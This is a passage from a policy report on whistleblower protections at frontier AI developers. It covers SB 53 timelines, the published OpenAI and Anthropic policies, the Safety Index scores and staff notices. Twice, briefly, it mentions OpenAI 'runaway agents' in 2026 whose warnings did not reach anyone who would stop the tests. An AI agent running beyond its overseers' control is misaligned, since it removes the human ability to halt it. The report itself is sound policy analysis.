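| OpenAI's policy, AI safety concern | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline |
| Google DeepMind's survey answer | 19 April | 12 May | 11 July |

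The only response legally due before the release is an acknowledgement to the Paris tester. Larkfield could send it on 19 April, send her San Francisco colleague nothing, and release the model on 22 April without missing a legal deadline. The San Francisco tester might not get her first update until 20 days after the release, and the Paris tester might not get feedback until 88 days after it.

Larkfield's officers and directors may not see the San Francisco report until 30 June, the end of the quarter. If the company had already given them its report for that quarter in early April, it could argue that the next one isn't due until 30 September. A court might reject that argument, but both dates fall long after the release.

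None of this makes the release itself lawful. If Larkfield had skipped a risk assessment that its safety framework required before release, it would violate SB 53 on 22 April regardless of how it had answered its staff.

The San Francisco tester could also call the Attorney General's hotline on 12 April, since SB 53 doesn't require her to report to the company first. Section 1107.1 sets no deadline for the state's response either. Following AIWI's advice to consult an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern could use up several of her ten days.

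### Faster answers and the risk of stalling

AIWI wants companies to publish their timelines for investigation and feedback, and any appeals process. This wouldn't oblige them to answer sooner, but the San Francisco tester would know on the first day whether to expect an answer before the release, and could take her report elsewhere if not.

A direct route to the board might help when a release is near. AIWI criticises OpenAI's policy for offering no appeal and no way for a dissatisfied employee to take her concern directly to the Safety and Security Committee. Google DeepMind's survey answer describes a right to escalate, but only after a missed deadline. Under that timetable, escalation in Larkfield's case would be possible on 20 April at the earliest, two days before the release, and an automatic receipt would be enough to prevent it.

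Some companies treat certain warnings as urgent. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alerting system that staff can use for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services. This description fits customer misuse better than concerns about an unreleased model. OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm after a severe automated alert, but the Raising Concerns Policy sets no deadline for replying to a safety researcher who reports the same danger.

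The objection to faster handling is that any employee could stall a product. If every report stopped a release until the company had investigated it, someone who had lost an argument about the launch could file one the night before, and another once the company closed the first. Even honest reports could cause long delays, because it can take weeks to establish what a model can do. OpenAI points out that people can disagree about AI safety in good faith, so some people who file reports will remain dissatisfied.

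This is a good argument against an automatic halt, but a much weaker one against a deadline for deciding whether to halt. A company could appoint someone with no stake in the launch date to decide within two working days whether the release should wait, and to send the decision and the reasons to the board. At Larkfield, the decision would be due on 14 April, leaving eight days to repeat a test. The employee could force a decision without dictating the result. AIWI and the Institute for Law & AI do not suggest this rule in their reviews of OpenAI's policy and SB 53, though it would fill a gap in both the policy and the law.

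Article 11 of the Directive allows member states to let authorities close repetitive reports that contain no meaningful new information, and deal with serious breaches first when many reports arrive at once. A company could apply both rules to its own channel. OpenAI already withholds protection from anyone who raises a concern they know to be false.

A reviewer who answers to the chief executive may also make a bad decision within the two days, writing that the risk is acceptable and letting the launch go ahead. A compulsory delay is easier to justify when the company plans to publish the model's weights, because it can't reverse that kind of release.

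A large frontier developer in California could make such a promise legally binding by writing it into its safety framework. But the Act penalizes companies for breaking their frameworks, which gives them a reason to leave the promise out.

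## What company policies say, and which are public

A company's whistleblowing policy can protect people whom the law leaves out, such as contractors, and can cover dangers far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. Outsiders, including prospective employees, can check whether it does only if the policy is public. By June 2026, OpenAI had published a general policy, and Anthropic had published one for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework it adopted voluntarily. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published only fragments, such as a code of conduct or a few sentences on a website.

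### What a usable policy specifies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies, and takes its standards for whistleblowing policies from the EU Directive, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and ISO 37002, an international standard for internal whistleblowing systems. An employee who finds a danger in an unreleased model needs a policy to tell her eight things:

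- Persons: whether it protects contractors, outside evaluators and former staff as well as employees.
- Concerns: whether she must identify a broken rule, or whether a danger is enough.
- Channels: where she can report, and whether she can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions.
- Investigators: who will examine the report, and whether they answer to the people she is accusing.
- Confidentiality: who will learn her name, and whether anyone may try to find it out.
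- Protection: what counts as retaliation, and what happens to a manager who retaliates.
- External rights: when she may go to a regulator or to the press.
- Unreleased models: whether the policy applies during training, testing and internal deployment.

### The two published policies

OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic published its policy in December 2025 and revised it in early 2026. The entries for Anthropic below come from AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), which describes the first version, and from the Future of Life Institute's scores for the revision.

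| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services; former staff and job applicants only where EU law requires it | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
| Concerns | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
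| Channels | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal and others for misconduct; Compliance or an anonymous line for AI safety | Several, including an anonymous line that uses software from NAVEX |
| Investigators | Compliance, Employee Relations or security teams for misconduct; Compliance and subject experts for AI safety | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
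| Confidentiality | Names go only to people who need to know | Confidential, with anonymous two-way contact |
| Protection | Retaliation can lead to dismissal | Bans retaliation and lists prohibited forms |
| External rights | Any authority, without telling OpenAI first; the press only within the limits of EU law | Outside authorities, but apparently not the press |
| Unreleased models | Yes | Yes, if the company has broken a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy |

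OpenAI's policy covers many more kinds of concern. Staff can report a danger even if nobody has broken a rule or the model hasn't been released, and the policy sets no minimum number of casualties. Its examples include gaps in red-teaming and emerging risks from new model capabilities. In the earlier cases, SB 53 didn't protect the researcher who expected about ten casualties or the freelance tester, but at OpenAI both would at least have the company's promise of protection.

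That promise has limits. OpenAI defines "good faith" as "a reasonable belief", so a researcher who draws an alarming conclusion from one ambiguous transcript may be no better protected than under SB 53. Its definition of retaliation includes subtle forms, such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a hostile manager could describe a bad review as either. Under the policy, contractors should also report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency.

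Anthropic's whistleblower policy covers breaches of only one document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, according to its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. The framework covers cyberattacks, whereas the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research.

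If an engineer learns that Anthropic has skipped a cybersecurity test promised in the compliance framework, she may have found a violation of SB 53. But Anthropic describes its anonymous channel as specifically for violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 requires an anonymous channel for her report too if she is a covered employee, and Anthropic may provide one under another policy. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles violations of law under separate policies that it had not published.

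What staff can report also changes whenever Anthropic rewrites its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July. The Future of Life Institute criticises version 3.0 for retreating from the company's commitments to pause development. An employee could once have reported a failure to pause as a breach, but it may no longer count as one.

### Investigators, anonymity and the press

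In December 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. The officer both applies the framework and receives complaints that the company has broken it. He probably understands these complaints better than HR would, but he may also be judging his own decisions.

OpenAI gives most of this work to its Compliance team. Investigators check for conflicts of interest, gather evidence and then agree the outcome of a misconduct case with "the appropriate manager". AIWI had criticised the 2024 policy for relying heavily on the company's lawyers, who owe their duty to the company rather than to the person reporting. It welcomes the change but finds nothing in the new policy about how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic 5 out of 10 and OpenAI 3 out of 10 for having an impartial recipient. It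 gives both companies 0 for a right of appeal.

OpenAI's 2026 policy also drops a useful protection. The earlier policy (OpenAI, 2024) prohibited staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who used its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line. OpenAI now says instead that it cannot use the metadata of an anonymous report to identify its author. But a manager could still try to guess who wrote the report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid that either.

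OpenAI promises employees in the EU that it will not reveal the identity of anyone who makes a report beyond authorised staff without that person's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. AIWI points out that this promise appears only in the policy's EU appendix, so an employee in Dublin has a clearer assurance than one in San Francisco.

OpenAI's policy is also clearer about regulators than about the press. It names the California Attorney General's hotline as a place to report "potentially catastrophic safety issues", but it lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct and mentions protection for going to the media only in the EU appendix. OpenAI (2026) adds in its announcement of the revised policy that staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, citing national security as a reason.

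### The companies without a public policy

Google's public Code of Conduct describes ways to raise concerns and bans retaliation, for contractors as well as employees. In a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google DeepMind said it had a public whistleblowing policy, gave a link to the code, and mentioned "several internal policies" on the subject. The institute does not count the code as a public whistleblowing policy.

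Google DeepMind said in its survey answers that its policies cover dangers that break no rule, pressure to compromise safety standards, and misleading statements to outsiders about AI capabilities. OpenAI claimed narrower coverage for its own policy, since it did not select misleading statements.

Meta gives its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy to the people the policy covers but does not publish it. In 2026, Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing protocols for AI-related risks, under which staff could report breaches of its safety framework or catastrophic dangers, anonymously if they wished. All reports, including any about the Chief AI Officer, would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

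xAI's policy appears to be the narrowest of those described in the 2025 survey. The company selected only violations of laws and regulations as concerns that its policy explicitly covers, and only reports to a competent authority as protected external reports. An xAI tester who found a dangerous but legal ability would get no clear protection from the company for telling her manager. She would have to rely on SB 53.

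Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel for "users" to report problems or fraud, but it has not published the policy. As a French company, it must follow France's version of the EU Directive once it has 50 workers. Its staff may therefore have much better legal protection than its public documents suggest.

The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as highly transparent about its internal whistleblowing system, though Microsoft is not among the nine companies in the Safety Index. That praise is for the company as a whole and does not establish that Microsoft protects staff who warn about a dangerous but legal model.

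These descriptions date from 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, so Meta may have finished its protocols since.

### How the Safety Index scores policies

The index assesses transparency and quality separately. For transparency, it distinguishes companies that publish nothing, fragments of their policy, or the full policy. It rates companies higher if their published policy doesn't rely on private documents, and higher still if they also publish evidence of results, such as the number of reports and how satisfied whistleblowers were.

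To rate quality, staff at the Future of Life Institute score 29 items from 0 to 10 and group them into five categories. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, so each of the four AI-specific items counts twice as much as each of the eight items on channels and coverage.

| Category, summer 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
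| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Overall, winter 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 | Not rated |

Google scores about as well as the two companies that have published policies, because the index gives credit for survey answers. Meta's score more than doubled between the two editions, although it didn't publish a policy. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only one of five American companies that hadn't answered the survey. Meta answered the next survey. In the same article, Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, cited Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy as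 an improvement. Google had been more open with the surveyors but still kept the policy private.

The index also gives an item zero when no information is available. A company that has an excellent private policy but doesn't answer the survey would get the same score as a company with no policy. Mistral's score of 0.5 is therefore mainly evidence that the company discloses little.

Some of the scores look wrong. OpenAI gets zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes a line that "allows us to communicate with you while maintaining your anonymity". It also gets zero for protecting reports to AI safety bodies and regulators, although its policy expressly protects reports to any authorised government agency. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for both in winter 2025, when an older, less detailed policy was in force. Full marks now would raise OpenAI's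 overall score from 5.4 to 6.1 and put it first.

Google's score seems to contain an arithmetic error. Google has 10 on each of the four AI-specific items but only 9 for the category, the same as in winter. With a 10 for the category, its overall score would be 5.8, ahead of Anthropic's 5.7. xAI's category scores also match its winter results better than they match its new item scores. The index is good enough to separate the top four companies from xAI and Mistral, but the order of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI means very little.

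Some companies also get high marks despite exceptions in their policies. OpenAI gets 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 10 for giving feedback within three months, but its stated timelines apply only to misconduct, not to AI safety concerns.

A separate indicator covers how companies have treated people who spoke up. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's policy scores reasonable but says the company undermines them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise it) and suppressing dissent in other ways. Seven outside experts weighed all this evidence, along with each company's structure, when grading governance and accountability. They gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+, and xAI and Mistral an F.

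### The "Publish Your Policies" campaign

AIWI began its campaign for publication in July 2025. More than 35 signatories supported it, including former employees of AI companies, legal experts and academics. On its campaign page, AIWI describes two levels of transparency it wants from AI companies.

A company that says only that a policy exists, and gives an email address or hotline, is at Level 0. At Level 1, which AIWI calls the minimum, a company publishes the policy itself, including who it protects, how investigations work and whether it creates rights that individuals can enforce. At Level 2, the company publishes evidence of how the system works in practice. When the campaign began, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies rated that had reached Level 1.

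AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it, and said AIWI had offered it help before and after the launch. The Information also reports the letter without naming the sender. Neither the letter nor the company's side is public, so it is unclear whether the company objected to the demand for publication or to the way AIWI had approached its staff.

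Anthropic published its policy five months after the campaign started, and OpenAI expanded its own a month later. AIWI counts 8 of its 13 recommendations as wholly or partly addressed in OpenAI's new policy, including three of the five it considered critical. But OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived.

Anthropic was under some regulatory pressure when it published its whistleblower policy, though AIWI describes it as the first major AI company to publish one without pressure from regulators or a scandal. SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect two weeks after AIWI announced the publication. Anthropic had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives publishing a whistleblower policy on the company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture. The campaign may have encouraged both companies, but the new laws gave them reasons to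 rewrite their policies anyway.

### Case numbers and outcomes

Level 2 would require companies to publish figures such as how many reports they received and resolved, how many were anonymous, how often reporters complained of retaliation, and how many reporters later left. None of the six companies in AIWI's ratings had done this. In the 2026 Safety Index, all nine companies score zero for regularly measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work.

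Companies in other industries already publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% did so, usually in their annual reports. It also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands, which ranked Google among the bottom three.

Anthropic has committed to "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews" of compliance with its reporting policy. According to AIWI, it has also informally shared information about how much staff use the reporting system, as part of a review with METR. Neither step commits the company to publishing regular figures.

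Large frontier developers should already have much of the data from the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires them to give their directors, so publishing yearly totals would take little extra work.

The totals would be hard to interpret, though. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier examples, discloses that it received two safety reports in 2027 and upheld neither. Its models may have been safe, its staff may have been afraid to report, or its investigators may have dismissed two good warnings. More reports would not necessarily be a bad sign, since Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits. Readers would learn more from several years of figures, along with the share of reports that were anonymous and what happened to the people who reported.

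Publishing small numbers can also expose the people who made the reports. If Larkfield added that one of its two reports concerned biological weapons, colleagues might guess which tester had written it. The company could avoid this by combining categories or publishing totals that cover a longer period.

### Reasons for keeping a policy private

Companies have said little about why they don't publish their whistleblowing policies. In summer 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy "Only applies to xAI employees". This is a weak reason, because prospective employees also need to know how the company would treat them. The wording also suggests that the policy leaves out contractors. In the next edition of its report, the institute found no explanation from xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions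 about whether they would publish.

Trade secrets are a more common worry. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. Transformer describes similar fears among executives. But these fears are about what whistleblowers might reveal, and a company can publish its reporting procedure without revealing anything about its models. AIWI argues that such policies contain no trade secrets, which is probably true of most of them. A company might reasonably withhold a few details, such as how its security team investigates leaks.

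A company's lawyers might also worry that a court could treat the policy as an implied contract, a risk that arises when the company gives the policy to its employees, even if it never publishes it. Publishing the policy mainly adds a risk of embarrassment, because journalists, regulators and competitors can then compare it with what the company does.

### Whether publication protects anyone

When a policy is public, outsiders can catch claims about it that the text doesn't support. The 2025 survey asked about external reports, including those to journalists as well as regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered that their policies fully protected such reports, though OpenAI's note mentioned only government agencies. The Future of Life Institute still gave both companies 10 for protecting public disclosure. In 2026, after Anthropic had published its policy and OpenAI had revised its own,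 the Institute gave Anthropic 0 and OpenAI 5. It doesn't explain the changes, but the published texts are the most likely reason.

However, OpenAI's 2024 policy was already public when it received its 10, so anyone could have seen that it protected reports to agencies and didn't mention the press. A public policy helps only if someone reads it carefully. Careful reading is also the only way to notice that OpenAI dropped its ban on identifying anonymous reporters.

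Publishing a policy does not make its promises enforceable. According to AIWI, OpenAI's policy doesn't establish that staff can enforce its ban on retaliation beyond their existing legal rights, and doesn't tell them that the ban may be a voluntary commitment. OpenAI also has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over its discussions of a whistleblower's report. If it did, an employee who sued over her dismissal might be unable to see what managers and lawyers had said about her.

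A good written policy does not show that the reporting channel works. In January 2026, AIWI considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's, but warnings that May and June about the company's runaway agents did not reach anyone who would stop the tests. This is not strong evidence against the policy, since nothing published suggests that fear kept anyone silent.

Employees also need to know how risky it is to report internally, which they can't learn from a policy. AIWI cites SEC figures suggesting that 95% of documented retaliation cases involve people who first reported internally, compared with 75% of successful whistleblowers. If both figures described the same population, people who first reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. But the figures describe different groups, and few of the cases are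 likely to involve AI companies, so the true ratio could be very different. Some gap is to be expected, because an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

A proper test of whether publishing a whistleblower policy has an effect would compare how often staff reported concerns and suffered retaliation before and after publication. OpenAI, which published its policy in October 2024, and Anthropic, which did so in December 2025, could make this comparison if they kept the records.

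## How staff are told, and whether they understand

A tester who finds a dangerous result can use whistleblower protections only if she knows about them, understands them, and trusts them enough to risk her job. The laws on notice mostly require only that companies deliver one, which is easy to check but doesn't show that staff understand or believe it. Understanding and trust are harder to measure, and the evidence about them from AI companies is weak.

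### The notice that SB 53 requires

Section 1107.1(d) of the California Labor Code, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to give "clear notice" of their rights and responsibilities to all covered employees, the staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It names two methods and asks for "either":

- Posting: the company displays a notice of rights at all times in any workplace it maintains. It must also make sure that new covered employees get an equivalent notice, and that those who work remotely get one periodically.
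- Yearly written notice: at least once a year, the company sends each covered employee a written notice of her rights, and makes sure that all of them receive and acknowledge it.

Some summaries present these alternatives as requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* describes both posting and a yearly notice that employees acknowledge as mandatory, and describes the notice as going to "all employees" rather than covered employees. Luskin says SB 53 requires companies to post rights in workplaces, but a company that sends the yearly notice doesn't have to post anything.

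Staff would be better off if companies followed Greenberg Traurig's version and used both methods, because each fills a gap in the other. A poster can go unread for years, and the posting option doesn't require the company to check whether anyone has read it. The yearly option produces an acknowledgement from everyone who gets the notice, but has no rule for people who join between notices.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier examples, chooses the yearly option. It sends its notice on 2 November 2026, shortly after it starts training its first frontier model, and a safety tester joins the next day. If the notice only has to go to people on staff when it is sent, hers isn't due until 2 November 2027. By then Larkfield will have tested the model, used it internally and released it.

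The tester has two arguments for getting a notice sooner. The Act requires one for "each covered employee" at least once each year, and if that means each calendar year, Larkfield owes her a notice by 31 December 2026. She can also argue that the basic duty is to give clear notice to all covered employees, so a method that misses someone doesn't satisfy it. Larkfield would answer that the Legislature included a rule for new staff in the posting option but not in the yearly notice option. The tester probably has the better case, since courts must construe the Act liberally, but the text doesn't settle the point. Larkfield could avoid the dispute by giving her the notice on her first day.

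An engineer who moves from a product team to the safety team becomes a covered employee on the day she transfers. A personnel system that sends the notice only to new hires would not send it to her.

The Act also sets no date for the first notice. Its protections began on 1 January 2026, and a company using the yearly option could argue that any date before the end of that year was soon enough. When the OpenAI team noticed the runaway agents in late May, it could have had legal protection for almost five months without the company yet being required to tell them. OpenAI may well have told them anyway, since its January policy names the Attorney General's hotline.

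### What the notice has to contain

The notice has to cover rights under section 1107.1 but doesn't have to explain section 1102.5, the only one of the two that protects staff outside the covered group. The Act also refers to employees' "responsibilities", although section 1107.1 doesn't give them any. A company could add warnings about confidentiality under that term, which might frighten staff out of making the reports that the notice is supposed to encourage.

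A notice that only copies the statute would leave it unclear which outside recipients staff can safely report to. Section 1107.1 protects reports to "the Attorney General" and "a federal authority". Luskin points out that the first could mean the Attorney General of California or of the United States, and that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The section's reference to the state whistleblower hotline suggests that California's Attorney General qualifies. A useful notice would include the hotline number and list the other recipients the company accepts as protected.

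To use the yearly option, a company has to decide which of its employees are covered. If it later dismisses someone who received the notice, she has some evidence that the company considered her covered, which could help if she has to argue in court that she meets the definition. Sending the notice to everyone informs more people but weakens that evidence, unless the company also tells each person whether it considers them covered.

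A company that gives staff no notice probably risks little. Greenberg Traurig warns of civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause, as Kodama and Chen quote it, covers missing safety documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow safety frameworks, not missing staff notices. An employee could sue for a violation of section 1107.1 and recover her legal fees if she won, but she would struggle to show how the missing notice had harmed her unless the company had also retaliated.

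### The EU Code and the federal bill

Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, commits signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of what would indicate one. They include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and making it readily available. Another is that anonymous surveys find staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so, and understand the company's safety framework.

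Kodama and Chen tell lab staff that signatories "commit to inform their workers annually", which overstates the text. The text lists informing workers annually as an example of how to show a healthy culture, and it joins its examples with "and/or", so a signatory can presumably show one in other ways. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also treats informing workers annually as an example.

The last item on the same list is the promise not to retaliate against people who inform the authorities, which Kodama and Chen also present as a commitment. A signatory that retaliated could hardly claim a healthy risk culture, but the promise's place on this list makes the Code's protection weaker than their guide suggests.

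The EU Whistleblower Directive is firmer, because Article 9 requires companies with at least 50 workers to provide clear and easily accessible information about how to report to the authorities. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also recommended that the European AI Office set up a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers and publicize it. The Office now has an online tool, but staff still need to be told that it exists.

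The Senate bill for the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not require employers to tell staff anything, whether by posting a notice, sending one or providing training. The only notification it mentions goes to the people named in a retaliation complaint, including the employer.

Employees could lose claims because of this omission. An employee who suffers retaliation would first have to complain to the Department of Labor under the aviation statute's procedures, probably within 90 days. The bill's six-year limit applies only to a later lawsuit, and a separate three-year limit runs from when the employee knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. Neither limit depends on when the employee learned of the right to complain.

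Under the bill, no contract, policy or condition of employment could waive an employee's rights, so a company could not get an employee who doesn't know her rights to sign them away. A duty to notify employees of these rights would be easy to add.

### What staff at AI developers know

The most specific claims about awareness come from AIWI's early research, which the host Nathan Labenz summarises in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with Karl Koch on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Most insiders at frontier developers did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and more than 90% of respondents could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half lacked confidence that they could judge whether something they had observed was a serious cause for concern, and none were confident that regulators would understand a concern and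 act on it effectively.

If half of staff can't tell whether a concern is serious, staff need examples of what to report and someone to ask, as well as a notice that lists their rights.

The percentages are uncertain. Koch says AIWI spoke to 170 governance researchers and "some insiders", and Labenz's summary does not give the number of insiders surveyed. If ten randomly chosen respondents all gave the same answer, for instance, the share of all staff who would give it could still be about 75%. The respondents were probably not a random sample either. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group may worry more than their colleagues, which would exaggerate the distrust. They may also know more about whistleblowing, in which case awareness among other staff would be even lower.

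Labenz discloses that he has donated to AIWI, helped it raise money and volunteered for it, so he is not a neutral reporter. He became interested after working on the team that tested GPT-4 before its release. He thought the project was too small and the safety measures ineffective. He consulted friends because he knew of no organisation that could advise him, then took his concerns to OpenAI's board. OpenAI then removed him from the testing programme. SB 53's notice goes only to employees, so a developer would not have to give it to an outside tester in his position today.

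AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, and the university's ethics board approved the structure and questions. The survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It has a five-minute core and a ten-minute extension, with questions about what concerns people could raise, how they evaluate them, what stops them from speaking up, and which channels they could use. Respondents can skip any question and need not name their employer. AIWI promises to publish a report, but no results appear to have come out by December 2026.

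AIWI has to check that anonymous respondents really work at these companies. It relies partly on how it recruits them, though it does not publish the details. It also asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, looks for contradictory responses, and monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Yet the same page promises "no metadata collection". AIWI probably means that it collects nothing that could identify anyone, but a nervous employee might notice the contradiction and close the page.

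The survey's results may be unrepresentative even if many people respond. Staff with a grievance have more reason to spend fifteen minutes on it, while the most frightened may avoid it. AIWI also tells potential respondents that it is building a coalition against federal preemption of AI law, which may put off people who disagree. Staff at one company may be especially hard to reach. Transformer links the cease-and-desist letter AIWI received to a campaign in which the group asked that company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels.

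AIWI has separately collected the stories of six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from inside frontier AI and big technology companies. They describe what people reported, what that achieved and what harm they suffered for it. Everyone in the collection spoke up in some form, so it can't show how many others didn't know how to.

The companies could find out whether staff understand the policy more easily than AIWI can. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked them about reporting channels, anonymity, deadlines and retaliation, but did not ask whether they train their staff or check that staff understand the policy. Adding those two questions would be a simple improvement.

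### Fear among staff and confidence among managers

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. The headline refers to safety, but the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so the figure would include someone who stayed quiet about an exaggerated sales claim. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than staff at frontier developers. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how many people have withheld a warning about a dangerous model.

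Of the respondents, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% cited fear of losing equity. An employee can't tell from a notice that only forbids "retaliation" whether the ban covers privately disparaging her to her next employer or the loss of unvested shares.

The federal bill expressly forbids blacklisting, whereas section 1107.1 only uses the word "retaliates". When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI in 2025 which forms of retaliation its policy explicitly prohibited, the company selected blacklisting among others. It added that its policy forbade retaliation, and that the law already treats dismissal, demotion and pay cuts as examples. An engineer, unlike a lawyer, might not know this. OpenAI's 2026 policy gives a fuller definition, which should help.

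Executives may not notice that employees are afraid to report problems. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at companies that use AI. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation, while 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns. These results don't strictly conflict, since an executive can fairly describe employees in general as comfortable if 70% of them feel safe. But a company that relied on its executives' impressions would overlook the other 30%.

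Staff also judge a notice by what happened to the last person who used it. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, and she and the company disagree about the reasons. Discussing her case, Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation is "its own message to everyone still inside the company". A yearly tick-box form is unlikely to outweigh that message.

### Whether better notices would help

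None of these surveys reports figures comparing people who had received a notice or training with people who had not, so the case for telling staff more has to be inferred from the reasons people give for staying silent. IZA World of Labor lists unfamiliarity with the procedures as one reason, and a notice can address that directly. A notice can also help the AIWI respondent who felt uncomfortable asking about her company's procedures, because if everyone receives the same explanation, nobody has to draw attention to herself by requesting it.

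An employee's acknowledgement of a notice is poor evidence that they understood it, though. Lawyers and policy specialists who had time to study the texts have misread SB 53's notice rules, its coverage of contractors and the force of the EU Code, so an engineer who clicks "I acknowledge" between meetings is unlikely to understand the rules better.

Understanding the law could make some people less willing to report. Luskin worries that SB 53's high thresholds will discourage staff who doubt that their concerns meet them. A notice that accurately explains the 50-casualty threshold might lead a tester who expects ten casualties to keep quiet. Her company's policy might protect her anyway, as OpenAI's does, so the notice should explain the law and the policy together. It should also make clear which promises a court would enforce and which depend on the company, because staff need to know this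 to weigh the risk of reporting.

Better communication also can't fix a reporting channel that doesn't work. If training persuades staff to use such a channel, they might file a burst of reports and then become more distrustful when nothing happens.

### What to tell staff, and when

The schedule below is an inference from the legal triggers and the survey evidence. It goes well beyond what the law requires, and nobody has tested it at an AI developer.

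| Moment | What the company should explain | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Joining, or moving into safety work | Whether the company regards her as a covered employee; whom she can tell inside and outside it; how reporting a danger differs from reporting a violation | The yearly notice may be months away |
| Before a major training run | That protection doesn't wait for release; who can stop the run; which early signs to report | Warnings may appear in unfinished versions of the model |
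| At least a month before release | Which safety promises the company must keep before launch; who can delay it; when a reporter can expect an answer | A later report may get no answer until the model is out |
| Every year | The full notice, with changes in law and policy since the last one | Laws, policies and people's jobs change |
| Leaving | Which reports she can still make, what protection she keeps, and how to reach the channel without a company account | She loses access to internal pages and colleagues |

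For a company's first frontier model, the message before training should add that SB 53 doesn't apply until the run begins.

The reminder before release also has to reach staff early enough for them to get answers to any questions. For Larkfield's April 2027 release, a good time would be December, when testing starts, followed by a shorter reminder in March.

The yearly notice should begin with what has changed. In summer 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy did not allow anonymous reports. SB 53 now requires large developers to accept them, but an employee who remembers the old policy might not think to look for an anonymous channel.

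Departing staff need a separate explanation because SB 53 may not protect reports they make after leaving. In its 2025 answers, xAI said that former employees had fewer reporting channels and less protection from retaliation than current ones. They should get this information in writing rather than having to work it out from their exit agreements.

People stop reading messages that arrive too often, so the reminders before training and release should be a few sentences long and specific to the model the recipients are working on. A manager could read one aloud at the meeting where the team agrees on its test plan.

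### How to test whether staff understand

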